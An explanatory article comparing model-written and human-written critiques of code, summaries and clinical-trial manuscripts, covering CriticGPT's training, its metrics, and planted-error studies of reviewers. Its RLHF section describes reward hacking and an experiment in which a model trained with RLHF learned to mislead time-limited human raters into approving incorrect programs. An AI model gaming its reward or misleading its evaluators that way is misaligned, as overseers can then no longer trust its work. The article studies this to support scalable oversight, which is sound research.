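# Model-written and human-written critiques compared: who finds more errors, and what follows

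## What a critique is and how human and model critics are compared

In AI research, a critique is a written account of what is wrong with a piece of work, usually a list of separate criticisms. The critic may be a person or a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Since 2022, researchers have compared the two on summaries, computer code and scientific papers to see which finds more of the real faults. The human critics are sometimes contractors, whom an AI company pays to rate or correct model output, and sometimes domain experts, who know the exact subject of the work at a research or professional level.

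A few lines of code show what a critique looks like. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, asked programmers for a function in the language Python that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside a folder named /safedir. Researchers at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, later gave ChatGPT the same task. Cut down to its essentials, the answer was this:

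```python
path = os.path.abspath(path)
if not path.startswith("/safedir"):
    raise FileAccessError
return open(path)
```

The first line turns the user's input into a full path and resolves any "..", which means "go up one folder" and is a common way to get out of a permitted folder. The second line checks that the result begins with /safedir. Anyone who tries the function on a few ordinary files will see it work.

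The check has two flaws. It compares characters rather than folders, so it accepts a file in a neighbouring folder called /safedir_old, whose path begins with the same eight characters. It also accepts a symbolic link (a file that points to another file) inside /safedir, even when the computer would follow that link to a file outside the folder.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) prints a critique of this answer written by CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to write critiques. The main comment, attached to the line with the check, calls the method insecure, names both holes and recommends `os.path.commonpath`, a function that compares whole folder names. The advice is good but incomplete. Comparing folder names closes the first hole, but the programmer still has to resolve symbolic links separately.

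### Why developers want the faults found

AI companies train their assistants partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual steps. Developers first train a model to imitate good answers that people wrote. Raters then compare two or more of the model's answers to the same question and pick the best. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers, so that the gap between two scores predicts how often raters will prefer one answer to the other. Finally, they train the assistant to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for changing too much from its starting behavior.

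This procedure measures whether raters approved of an answer, not whether the answer is right. Suppose a rater tries the file-path function on one permitted file and one forbidden file, sees the correct behaviour both times, and prefers it to a longer, clumsier answer that handles symbolic links properly. The reward model then scores the simple check a little higher, and the next version of the assistant writes it a little more often. Training can therefore reward a fault that raters miss if the sound alternative looks worse to them. Liu and colleagues discuss this as reward hacking, in which training drives the assistant towards answers that the reward model overrates. This can happen even if the reward model is accurate on average, because training favours the answers that it scores too highly.

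Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) produced the effect in an experiment, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave people ten minutes to decide whether a program written by a model, either before or after RLHF, was correct. A pilot had shown that people mostly ran two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. After training, approval of its programs rose by 14.3 percentage points, but their correctness barely changed. The model was small even for its time, and the reward was a stand-in for human judgement, so the increase may differ for a current assistant. But the mechanism requires only that raters have limited time.

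Raters can also make the opposite error. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that they may mark down a correct answer they cannot follow.

Developers have computers check answers instead of people where they can, mostly in mathematics and coding. Liu and colleagues treat these automatic rewards as a complement to RLHF, since they exist only for some tasks and usually capture a narrow part of what makes an answer good. Even in code, they depend on the test writer's foresight. If whoever wrote the tests didn't think of similarly named folders or symbolic links, the tests would miss both flaws in the file-path function.

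The problem grows as models improve, because their mistakes get subtler while the raters stay much the same. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) argues for giving raters a model's help for this reason. Methods that help people judge AI output they could not judge well unaided are called scalable oversight. Researchers also use the term for the problem itself, and their definitions vary in scope. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites a 2016 definition about making good use of limited human oversight in training. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) uses a more demanding definition, which is about supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task needs.

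Critiques are about the simplest method available. The case for them assumes that checking a bug somebody has pointed out is easier than finding it, as Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) state openly in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. This is clearly true for the file-path function. A programmer might stare at the check for a long time without seeing anything wrong, but after reading "similarly named directories" could create /safedir_old and confirm the fault in a minute. The assumption is less clearly true when a criticism concerns an obscure software library or a step in a long proof, where checking the claim may take nearly as much knowledge as making it.

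### Recall, precision and the trouble with one score

Two measures, recall and precision, describe most of what a good critique does. Recall is the share of the real faults that the critique mentions, and precision is the share of its criticisms that are true. Suppose a program has four faults worth fixing, and a critic makes six criticisms. Three each describe a different one of these faults, one is true but petty, and two are false. Recall is then three out of four, or 75%, and precision is four out of six, or 67%.

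The two false criticisms describe faults that do not exist. AI researchers often call such invented problems hallucinations. For example, the full version of ChatGPT's file-path function catches the missing-file error, so a critic who wrote that the function crashes on a missing file would be inventing a problem.

A nitpick is a true criticism too minor to be worth making. Nitpicks count as correct when precision is measured, so a critique can have perfect precision and still waste the reader's time. Deciding what is too minor takes judgement, and studies draw the line in different places. OpenAI describes nitpicks as small, unhelpful complaints. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, experts had a category for correct points that would be "better removed from the review", but a remark about a typo could stay.

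Many real criticisms fall between these categories. CriticGPT's critique of the file-path function also included a complaint that the function opens files only for reading, with a warning that this might create vulnerabilities. The observation is true, but the warning is hard to credit, since a program that can only read a file can do less damage than one that can also change it. McAleese and colleagues concede that the critique overstates the severity of its lesser points. Two careful raters could disagree about whether this complaint is a nitpick or an invented problem.

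Readers also want things from a critique that recall and precision don't measure. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), which deals with corrections to video descriptions, requires critiques to be accurate (roughly precision), complete (roughly recall) and constructive, meaning that they explain how to fix the error.

Recall is also hard to measure because it requires a full list of the real faults, which nobody has for most work. McAleese and colleagues therefore asked their raters a narrower question, whether the critique mentioned one particular bug that the researchers already knew about. For invented problems and nitpicks, the raters marked on a scale from 1 to 7 whether the critique contained at least one. This is cruder than precision, because a critique with one false claim out of ten and a critique with nine both contain at least one.

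Even with perfect measurements, it can be unclear which of two critiques is better. McAleese and colleagues describe this problem in general terms, and an invented example illustrates it. A program that moves money between bank accounts accepts negative amounts, so a customer can take £500 from a stranger by sending them minus £500. The program also has a badly named variable and a misspelt comment. Critique A reports the negative amounts but also falsely claims that the program fails for transfers above £10,000. Critique B reports the variable name and the spelling mistake.

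| | Critique A | Critique B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 50% | 100% |
| Recall, if only the serious fault counts | 100% | 0% |
| Recall, if all three faults count equally | 33% | 67% |

B has higher precision, but which critic has higher recall depends on which faults are listed. Statisticians often combine the two measures by taking their harmonic mean, which is twice their product divided by their sum, but the ranking still depends on the list. A scores 0.67 and B scores 0 when only the serious fault is listed, compared with 0.40 for A and 0.80 for B when all three are.

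Most programmers would choose A, because they could test the false claim, discard it and fix the theft. But a rater who cannot run the program might mark down sound code because of a false claim. So the right balance depends on who reads the critique and what they can check. McAleese and colleagues say they do not know the right balance for RLHF. They judged it too expensive to find out, because developers would have to collect training data separately at each setting and see which produced the best assistant.

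### Preference rates and Elo

Many studies ask raters which critique they prefer overall. The preference rate is how often raters choose one critic's text over another's, counting each tie as half a win. If critic A wins 55 of 100 comparisons, ties 16 and loses 29, its preference rate is (55 + 8) / 100, or 63%.

Raters don't have to choose between critiques directly. McAleese and colleagues showed raters four critiques of the same answer side by side, without saying who had written which, and had them score each from 1 to 7 on several qualities. A critique that scored 2 counted as better than one that scored 1. The researchers used this method because people are more consistent when they compare critiques side by side than when they score them on an absolute scale. Two raters may give the same critique a 5 and a 3 but still agree on how the critiques rank.

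With more than two critics, a table of preference rates gets hard to read, and researchers often convert it into Elo ratings, a system first designed for chess players. Each critic gets a single number R, and the ratings are set so that this formula fits the observed preferences as closely as possible:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Equal ratings give a probability of one half. To go from a preference rate P to a gap in ratings, one turns the formula round:

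R_A − R_B = 400 × log10(P / (1 − P))

A preference rate of 63% means odds of 0.63 to 0.37, or about 1.70 to 1. The base-10 logarithm of 1.70 is about 0.231, and multiplying that by 400 gives a gap of about 92 points. A rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, which have a logarithm of about 0.602 and give a gap of about 241 points. The same increase in percentage adds more points when the rate is already high. Going from 50% to 63% adds about 92 points, while going from 80% to 93% adds over 200.

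The formula is a rescaled version of the Bradley–Terry model that Liu and colleagues give for fitting reward models in RLHF. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so a critic's rating of 1,200 in one study is not comparable with a rating of 1,200 in another.

The Elo formula also assumes that one number is enough to describe a critic. If A beats B 63% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, the rating gaps add up to about 333 points, and the formula predicts that A will beat C about 87% of the time. Raters' actual choices may not match this prediction. For example, they might prefer A to B because A finds more faults, but prefer C to A because C's critiques are shorter and contain no false claims.

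A preference rate measures how often raters prefer one critic's critiques to another's. A rate of 63% does not mean that the preferred critic found 63% of the faults, or 63% more than the other. Raters also respond to style, and McAleese and colleagues warn that preference rates may therefore make models look better than they are.

### The kinds of study

In planted-error studies, researchers put faults into a work on purpose and see which of them each critic finds. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* describes one in which investigators put nine errors into reports of clinical trials and gave the reports to peer reviewers. In second looks, a critic reviews work that people have already approved, and someone then checks whether the faults it reports are real. In a blind choice, raters read two critiques of the same work without knowing who wrote them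 and pick the better one. In *ProReviewer* (2026), which compares only AI systems, a coin flip decided the order of the two critiques. In item-by-item marking, experts judge each criticism separately, for example by asking whether it is correct, then whether it matters, then whether the reviewer gave enough evidence for it. Surveys in live use collect the opinions of people who received AI critiques in their ordinary work, such as the authors and committee members in a pilot that *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) describes. In team experiments, a person works from a model's critique. The contractors of McAleese and colleagues, for instance, could keep, edit or delete the model's comments and add their own.

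## Experiments against paid contractors: summaries and code

### Summaries in 2022

In 2022, people were still clearly better critics than language models. Saunders and colleagues trained models to find faults in short summaries and compared the results with critiques by contractors, whom OpenAI paid by the hour. All the contractors were fluent in English, and most were native speakers. The models had learned from critiques by people in the same group.

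Each summary covered one aspect of a text, which could be a short story, a Wikipedia article or a web page. One story is about a quiet king who takes the narrator adventuring, and only its last words reveal that the king is Steve, a character in the video game Minecraft. The task was to summarise the story's setting, and the answer placed it in a medieval kingdom. The critique read, "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game." Contractors were told to keep each critique to one fault and to be specific.

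Contractors read model-written summaries, listed the faults roughly from worst to least bad, and graded each as minor, medium, major or critical. Saunders and colleagues then trained a model to predict what a contractor would write, using about 15,000 of these critiques and about 19,000 more from related tasks. They acknowledge that a model trained this way is unlikely to write a critique that no contractor would have written.

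The researchers compared the trained model with contractors and with a second model built from the same base. The second model followed the style of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, but had no training in critique. The researchers gave it either instructions alone or instructions with a few examples. Contractors then judged whether each critique was helpful, meaning that it pointed out a legitimate shortcoming. To check for nitpicking, they also marked whether it was clearly and unambiguously helpful.

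Human critiques did much better than those of either model. The trained model came second and the InstructGPT-style model last, though its critiques were more helpful than the researchers had expected.

The result probably slightly overstates how well the contractors did against the model, because Saunders and colleagues compared the two only on summaries in which a person had found something to criticise. This restriction is sensible, since a perfect summary gives a critic nothing to find, but it also excludes every summary whose faults people had overlooked, where a model could have shown an advantage.

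The task suited people. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), a short account of the same research, says that people need only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary and that the models were not more capable than people. There was also no answer key, and two contractors comparing critiques of the same summary agreed about 75% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

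Part of the disagreement arises because readers want different amounts of detail from a summary. *AI written critiques help humans notice flaws*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, gives a randomly chosen example in which a model summarised the main context of a text about a 1997 cricket tournament, then criticised its own summary for leaving out the winners. The post's author, who used to work with the team, thought the example typical and not very satisfying, because it is unclear how much detail the summary should have contained. A reader who wanted to know who won would call the omission a fault, while another might call the criticism a nitpick.

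There were already signs that the models would catch up. Saunders and colleagues tested models at five levels of ability and found that the more capable ones wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault. Contractors found nothing to criticise in over 30% of the best models' summaries, compared with under 15% for the worst. The researchers cautioned that they had no strong reason to think the trend was fundamental.

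### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

Two years later McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, tried again with CriticGPT, a much stronger model from the GPT-4 family. They gave it the harder task of criticising computer code. Unlike the earlier model, it learned from ratings of critiques as well as from examples of text.

The researchers started with ChatGPT's answers to programming requests. They selected answers in which at least half the lines were in Python and kept only the largest block of code from each. A contractor then edited the code to insert a bug.

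One example starts with a correct function that makes a list of n empty lists:

```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [[] for _ in range(n)]
```

The contractor changes the second line:

```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [[]] * n
```

The new version creates only one empty list and refers to it n times, though it looks like a neater way of doing the same thing and prints the same result. If a program later adds a name to the first list, the name shows up in all of them. After planting the bug, the contractor wrote a description of it as if they had caught it while reviewing a colleague's code.

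The contractor then had a critic model review the altered code and checked that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. If the model caught the bug every time, the contractor tried to plant a subtler one. McAleese and colleagues did not enforce this rule strictly, but they report that it made the bugs noticeably subtler for both the research team and the models. They replaced the critic twice during the project, so contractors designed many of the bugs to get past ChatGPT and many others to get past an early CriticGPT.

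The same contractor then rated four critiques of the altered code without knowing their sources. Three came from models, and the fourth was the contractor's own description of the bug. Besides answering the questions about the known bug, nitpicks and invented problems, the contractor judged whether each critique missed any other clear and severe problem, how concise it was, and how good it was overall compared with the other three. On the factual questions, the middle rating, 4, meant "I'm unsure". Contractors also had to explain their ratings, and a more experienced colleague checked a random sample, about 14% of the tasks for a typical contractor.

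The contractor who planted a bug also judged whether critiques caught it because, OpenAI explains, that person can easily tell. But contractors rated their own descriptions higher than independent raters did, though they occasionally admitted that a model's critique was better. This bias affected the training data. In the final comparisons with human critics, nobody rated their own work.

Planting bugs is expensive, but McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI give several reasons not to rely on ratings of critiques of ordinary ChatGPT answers instead. Many ordinary answers contain no severe fault, so there is little to learn from them. Raters may also be unable to check an obscure claim in a critique, and may not notice when a critique leaves out something important. The researchers trained some critics without planted bugs, and these did much worse on both planted and natural bugs. GPT-4 stood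 in for the human raters in this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the main results, but the difference was large.

From this point the training followed the usual steps of RLHF. The researchers trained a reward model to predict how contractors would rank critiques overall, then used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that raises a model's scores through many small changes. CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same pre-trained model, but CriticGPT received less further training, so ChatGPT is a fairly demanding comparison.

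### Choosing among 28 critiques

CriticGPT's training led it to make fewer false claims but also to leave out real faults. The researchers therefore added a search, called Force Sampling Beam Search, that runs each time the model writes a critique.

A CriticGPT critique consists of passages quoted from the code, each followed by a comment. During the search, a program forces the model to start another quotation, so that it has to comment on another part of the code. The search produces 4 × [2 × (4 − 1) + 1] = 28 candidates for each piece of code. This is consistent with a four-round search in which the first round produces four candidates and each later round produces four continuations of each of the two best so far.

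The program then picks the critique with the highest value of

score = r + λh

where r is the reward model's score, h is the number of highlighted passages, and λ is a number called the length modifier.

An invented example shows what λ does. Critique A highlights two passages and has a reward score of 1.0. Critique B highlights five passages but has a reward score of only 0.4, perhaps because two of its comments look doubtful. If λ is 0.1, A gets 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.2 and B gets 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, so the program picks A. The two tie when λ is 0.2, and the program picks B at higher values. If λ is 0.3, for example, A gets 1.6 and B gets 1.9.

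Users can therefore make the critic more thorough or more careful by changing one number, without retraining it. McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which produced critiques ranging from short to long for this search. Unless they say otherwise, their CriticGPT results use the middle setting, which highlights four passages on average.

### What the models and the contractors found

The researchers compared the critics on two sets of code. One contained planted bugs held out of training. The other contained natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made by itself and a contractor had caught during ordinary rating work.

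Both models caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did, and CriticGPT caught the most. The contractors came from the group that rated answers for ChatGPT's training, and they typically spent about fifty minutes on a critique. ChatGPT's result is in some ways more striking than CriticGPT's, because it was only prompted, not specially trained, to write critiques.

Raters also preferred the models' critiques overall, but by a much smaller margin on natural bugs:

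| Bugs | Comparison | Preference rate for CriticGPT | 69% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | CriticGPT against contractors | above 80% | not stated |
| Natural | CriticGPT against contractors | 62.8% | 60.5% to 65.1% |
| Natural | CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6% to 65.8% |

The two rates near 63% are both correct but easy to confuse. OpenAI's announcement gives 63% for CriticGPT against ChatGPT, while the paper's abstract gives 63% for CriticGPT against contractors.

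A 69% interval covers about one standard error on each side of the estimate. The more common 95% interval would be nearly twice as wide, roughly 58% to 67% for CriticGPT against contractors. The lower end is still well above 50%, so CriticGPT's win is unlikely to be due to chance.

The table also suggests that the contractors did better on natural bugs than the headline result implies. CriticGPT beat them by almost the same margin as it beat ChatGPT, so if the raters' choices followed the Elo formula, ChatGPT and the contractors would have been about level. A model therefore seems to have needed special training to beat the contractors on natural bugs, although ChatGPT beat them on planted bugs without it.

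To estimate how much the training helped, McAleese and colleagues trained a range of smaller models, the smallest with about one ten-thousandth of the computing power used for GPT-4's pre-training (the first stage, when a model learns to predict text). Larger models missed fewer planted bugs, and at every size, a model with CriticGPT's training missed fewer than one with ChatGPT's. The researchers extrapolated from the trend for ChatGPT's training and estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times more pre-training computing power to match CriticGPT, even when CriticGPT didn't use its search.

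The researchers call this a naive extrapolation, and it applies only to planted bugs, the kind CriticGPT was trained on. On natural bugs, CriticGPT without the search could be less thorough than ChatGPT, because it had learned to leave out many types of error that contractors rarely planted. Some of the shortfall was due to ChatGPT's longer training. CriticGPT had higher precision and recall on natural bugs than a version of ChatGPT whose training run was closer in length to its own.

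### More bugs, more false alarms

The contractors did better than both models on one measure, writing critiques with far fewer nitpicks and invented problems. CriticGPT produced fewer of these than ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues say the rate was still quite high.

An example in the CriticGPT paper shows how awkward an invented problem can be for the reader. A participant in the security study by Perry and colleagues had written a function to encrypt a message. The encryption library returns a tag with the encrypted text so the recipient can check that nobody has altered the message, but the function discards the tag. CriticGPT correctly points out this weakness. It also objects to the name under which the code loads the library, pycryptodome, claiming that a different name is preferred.

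McAleese and colleagues say that at least one of the comments describes an invented problem, but they don't say which. It is probably the comment about the name, because the code uses the correct name for Pycryptodome and the other name belongs to a separate edition of the library. A contractor who didn't know this would have to look it up, since the comment is worded as confidently as the correct one about the tag.

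The researchers found that a critic was more likely to catch a bug the more claims it made. They also found that the models that invented more problems tended to catch more bugs. Some of this is simple arithmetic. Suppose that each comment has a 25% chance of naming the bug and a 10% chance of being false, and that the comments are independent of one another. These numbers are made up, but they show the pattern:

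| Comments in the critique | Chance of naming the bug | Chance of at least one false claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% |
| 2 | 44% | 19% |
| 4 | 68% | 34% |
| 6 | 82% | 47% |

The critic in the bottom row makes more comments than the one in the top row, but it is no better at programming and no less honest.

The contractors made fewer comments than the models. This difference in length could by itself explain part of the models' lead in finding bugs and part of the contractors' lead in avoiding false claims. The effect of length is hard to isolate because the rating form did not count false comments.

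Writing longer critiques is a legitimate way to find more bugs. If a contractor spends fifty minutes on a program and reports one problem, a model that reports four in much less time may be more useful, even if one of the four is wrong. But the result doesn't show that each of the model's observations was better than each of the contractor's.

The search does better than adding comments at random because the reward model scores every candidate, so a longer critique is chosen only if its extra comments don't lower the score too much. By changing λ, McAleese and colleagues could trade thoroughness against false claims, and the trade-off was better than with ChatGPT and the same reward models. Contractors who worked from CriticGPT's comments achieved a better trade-off than CriticGPT alone did at any setting of λ.

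### Which way the design leans

The rule for choosing planted bugs counts against the models because it removes bugs that models find easy, and there was no matching rule to remove bugs that contractors find easy. If a critic catches a bug nine times out of ten, the chance that it catches the bug in all three attempts is 0.9³, or about 73%, so a strictly enforced rule would reject the bug most of the time. A bug that the critic catches only half the time would pass in seven cases out of eight.

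CriticGPT had trained on many bugs planted by the same group of contractors, so it may have learned which kinds they tend to plant. That could better explain its lead over ChatGPT than why both models beat the contractors. It can't explain the latter because ChatGPT had no such training and still beat them.

A clumsy edit in an otherwise tidy program could also reveal the bug's location to a model that is sensitive to style. To test for this, McAleese and colleagues trained separate models to detect whether a contractor had tampered with a program. Small models did poorly at this, which suggests that there was no simple giveaway, although larger ones did better. In the tenth of cases where the largest detector was most confidently wrong, critics still caught about 54% of the bugs, so they were probably not relying only on the same clues as the detector.

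The natural bugs gave human critics an advantage, for the same reason as the summaries in the 2022 study. Each bug was collected because a contractor had noticed it and described it clearly, so mistakes that contractors overlook were missing. The researchers confirmed that these bugs were less severe than the planted ones and that human critics covered them more completely. CriticGPT's 63% is therefore more impressive than it looks. A fair sample of ChatGPT's mistakes would include some that no contractor had caught, and the models would probably do better on it relative to people.

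Models probably overtook contractors on this sort of work between 2022 and 2024, but the two studies don't show why. The later study used code instead of summaries, GPT-4 as the base model, and RLHF instead of imitation. Code may suit models better, since reviewing it requires knowing a great many libraries, unlike reviewing a summary of a short story. ChatGPT's success on planted bugs does show that a model no longer needed special training as a critic to beat contractors, at least on that test.

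The preference rates deserve less weight than the bug counts. OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write critiques that contractors would rate highly, and contractors from the same group then gave the ratings in the final comparison. The training could have taught it to find more faults, but also to sound more convincing to this group. Critiques are supposed to help with this weakness of RLHF, but a critic trained with RLHF can have it too. A smooth style is less likely to affect the bug counts, because raters had a description of each known bug when they judged whether a critique mentioned it.

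Agreement between raters supports this. Contractors agreed considerably more often on whether a critique mentioned the known bug than on whether it contained a nitpick or covered all the severe problems. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, especially on natural code with no bug description to refer to. They agreed much more on this when the bugs were planted and came with a description.

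McAleese and colleagues attribute the improvement to the description, which gives both raters something definite to look for. That is plausible, but the planted bugs, which had descriptions, were also of a different kind and more severe on average, so raters might have agreed more about them anyway. A cleaner test would show the same code to two groups of raters and give only one group the description.

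A description of a known bug can also narrow the raters' attention. Suppose it describes a list that the program copies incorrectly, and a critic misses this but finds that strangers can read private files. The critic gets the lowest mark on the question about the known bug. The discovery could earn credit on the form's other questions, but only if the rater recognises that it is real. The models probably lost more credit this way than the contractors did, because they made more comments, though nobody measured it.

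A more serious gap is that every program in both collections had a known bug, so the comparisons don't measure how often each critic would raise a false alarm over correct code. A company would need to know that before using a critic on all of an assistant's answers. A person who finds nothing wrong can say so, whereas CriticGPT, under the standard search, highlights about four passages on average. OpenAI also tried CriticGPT on answers that a first rater had called flawless, but that test did not compare model critiques with human ones.

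Outsiders can't easily settle these questions by reanalysing the results, because OpenAI did not release the CriticGPT data. It did publish the data from the 2022 study, including tens of thousands of human critiques and judgements of critiques.

Finally, the programs were small. The answers in the training data averaged between 300 and 400 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and the critic saw one block of code at a time, without access to the project's other files. Each planted bug was one that a contractor could insert with an edit and explain in a few sentences. Many serious bugs in real software are different. For example, one file might store a time in seconds while another expects milliseconds, and neither looks wrong by itself. McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs that are spread across many lines.

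The researchers also tried some harder problems, taken from programming contests, with discouraging results. They had to have ChatGPT attempt each problem many times to find correct and incorrect solutions that people struggled to tell apart. An early critic, without the search, failed to spot the mistakes in the incorrect solutions. The researchers suspect that the test put the critic at a disadvantage, because they had used much more computing power to produce the solutions than to criticise them. They did not test whether a critic with more computing power would have done better.

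In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe a later OpenAI code reviewer that can read a whole project and run its code. They say its predecessor, CriticGPT, was built for simpler tasks and was not suitable for practical use.

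## Errors planted in scientific papers

Medical journals planted errors in manuscripts to test their reviewers long before OpenAI's contractors inserted bugs into code. Researchers alter a manuscript, often one that a journal has already accepted, send it out for review and count how many of the planted errors each reviewer mentions. This measures each reviewer's recall on those errors without asking anyone whether the review was good.

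Most of the manuscripts in these tests are reports of randomised controlled trials, in which chance decides which patients get a treatment. An invented example shows how changing one sentence of the methods section can introduce a flaw that ruins the trial. In the original report, a computer drew up a random list and staff in another building kept it secret. In the altered version, patients admitted on odd dates get the new drug and those admitted on even dates get the old one. The doctor now knows in advance which drug a patient will get, and can keep a very sick patient off the new drug by delaying admission a day. If the patients on the new drug do better, that may be because they were healthier to begin with.

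### Human reviewers before language models

Reviewers did badly when tested with planted errors. In *Effect on the quality of peer review of blinding reviewers and asking them to sign their reports* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn put eight weaknesses into a paper that the British Medical Journal (BMJ) had accepted. On average, reviewers commented on two of them.

In *Who reviews the reviewers?*, Baxt and colleagues (1998) planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in a fictitious manuscript about a migraine drug and sent it to the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal. Reviewers who recommended rejection found 39% of the major errors, and those who recommended acceptance found 17%. About two thirds of all reviewers did not notice that the paper's conclusions didn't follow from its results.

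Schroter and colleagues (2008) ran a larger test, reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* They recruited 607 BMJ reviewers and gave them three trial reports to review. The reports came from published trials, and *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* notes that the researchers removed the authors' names and other identifying details. Each report had nine major errors and five minor ones.

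| Manuscript | Mean number of major errors found | Share of the nine |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.58 | 29% |
| Second | 2.71 | 30% |
| Third | 3.0 | 33% |

The small rise may not mean that any reviewer improved. Some reviewers did not return every paper, so the more diligent ones may have made up more of the later groups. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of peer review, gives the number of reviewers per paper as between 418 and 522.

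Some of the reviewers received training between papers, either in person or from a self-taught package, but it had only small effects. The reviewers were not rushing, either. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, which pools several trials, reports that reviews in the BMJ's training trial took a mean of 116.9 minutes with training and 108.5 minutes without.

Individual reviewers varied widely around these averages. The standard deviation on the first paper was 1.9 errors, and *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* reports that nearly a quarter of reviewers found one major error or none. Reviewers noticed biased randomisation, the kind of fault in the odd-and-even example, more often than any other error. Over 60% of those who rejected a paper mentioned this fault, compared with under 40% of those who didn't reject it.

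The low scores are partly excusable because a reviewer writes for an editor who has to decide whether to publish. A reviewer who explains that biased allocation of patients makes the results untrustworthy, and recommends rejection, has given the editor most of what they need. The researchers would still record only one error found out of nine. This doesn't excuse the reviewers who found few errors and recommended acceptance, since they had no reason to stop looking.

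### Fifteen models and the same manuscripts

In October 2026, Brian and colleagues posted a study that extends the 2008 test to 15 language models. Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California led the work. The study compares the models with the 607 BMJ reviewers from the original test, who found 27% of the planted errors. According to Geekweek Interia's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report, the weakest model found 53% and the best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, found 96%.

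The human figure is slightly lower than any in the table above, probably because it also includes the five minor errors. If so, the average reviewer found about four of the 14 errors in a manuscript, while the weakest model found seven and Opus 5.5 found 13.

A Russian news report, *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Gomenyuk, 2026), also gives scores for two of OpenAI's models, 94% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 86% for GPT-6 Luna. The models averaged between 1.4 and 16.3 minutes per review, so even the slowest took about a seventh of the time the BMJ's reviewers spent.

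Gomenyuk's subheading gives Opus 5.5 a score of 99%, not 96%. Both numbers appear to be right, because Brian and colleagues used two sets of manuscripts, and Geekweek Interia explains that Opus 5.5 reached 99% on the newer set. No human reviewers took part in that half of the test, so 96% is the better number to compare with the 27%.

The altered BMJ papers are old, so they, or articles about them, might have been in a model's training data. To check for memorisation, Brian and colleagues also used a second set of papers, randomised trials published in 2026, with the same 14 types of error. Opus 5.5 did at least as well on these, so it was probably not relying on memorised text from the old manuscripts. The new set can't rule out familiarity with the types of error, which the medical literature has discussed for years.

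Several other features of the comparison probably favour the models, though it is hard to believe that they account for the whole gap.

The human reviewers may have had a vaguer task than the models. Geekweek Interia reports that they did not know the manuscripts contained deliberate errors, and instructions can matter a great deal. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, put 145 errors into 55 machine-learning papers and had two models review them. The models found 12.1% of the errors when given an ordinary request for a review, and 22.2% when one extra sentence told them to verify the paper's content. The human reviewers might also have found more if they had known that the papers contained planted errors.

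The marking may also have differed. Two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, decided which errors each review had caught, without knowing who had written it. They worked from a fixed answer key, which leaves much less room for taste than asking which review is better, but still leaves some. For example, if a review asks for "more detail on how patients were allocated", one judge might count this as catching the odd-and-even allocation, while a stricter one would want the review to state that the allocation was not random. If the AI judges were more lenient than the people who scored the 2008 reviews, part of the gap comes from the marking. One of the judges was also closely related to the winning model and might have interpreted its wording generously.

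Journals also rarely rely on one reviewer. Suppose that half of all reviewers notice the biased randomisation and that 26% notice each of the other eight major errors. These rates are invented, but they give the 2008 average for the first paper, 2.58 errors. The chance that at least one of three randomly chosen reviewers notices an error is

1 − (1 − p)³

where p is the chance that one reviewer does. That gives 87.5% for the randomisation and about 59% for each of the others, or 5.6 errors out of nine. A panel of three would therefore find about 63% of the major errors. This is more than the weakest model found of all the errors, but still far behind the best.

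So the strongest models would probably beat BMJ reviewers at this task under fairer conditions as well. It is less clear how far the result extends beyond clinical trials. Alharbi's models missed 78% of the errors even when told to verify, and their average scores for the papers, including those the conference had rejected, were between 7.0 and 8.1. Human reviewers' averages ranged from 3.4 to 6.8. The whole explanation may be that those models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large-124B, are much weaker than Opus 5.5, but the task also differed. Alharbi's papers had fewer than three planted errors each, compared with 14 in a BMJ manuscript, and machine learning has no equivalent of the standard list of things that can go wrong in a randomised trial. Alharbi did not ask people to look for the planted errors, and benchmarks such as FLAWS and PaperAudit-Bench do not compare models with people either.

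### Why long lists do well

A reviewer who makes the same 14 complaints about every clinical trial could score close to 100% on the BMJ manuscripts without reading them. Each manuscript contains all the planted errors, so all those complaints would be correct. Adding thirty false complaints would not lower the score, because it counts only the planted errors that a review mentions.

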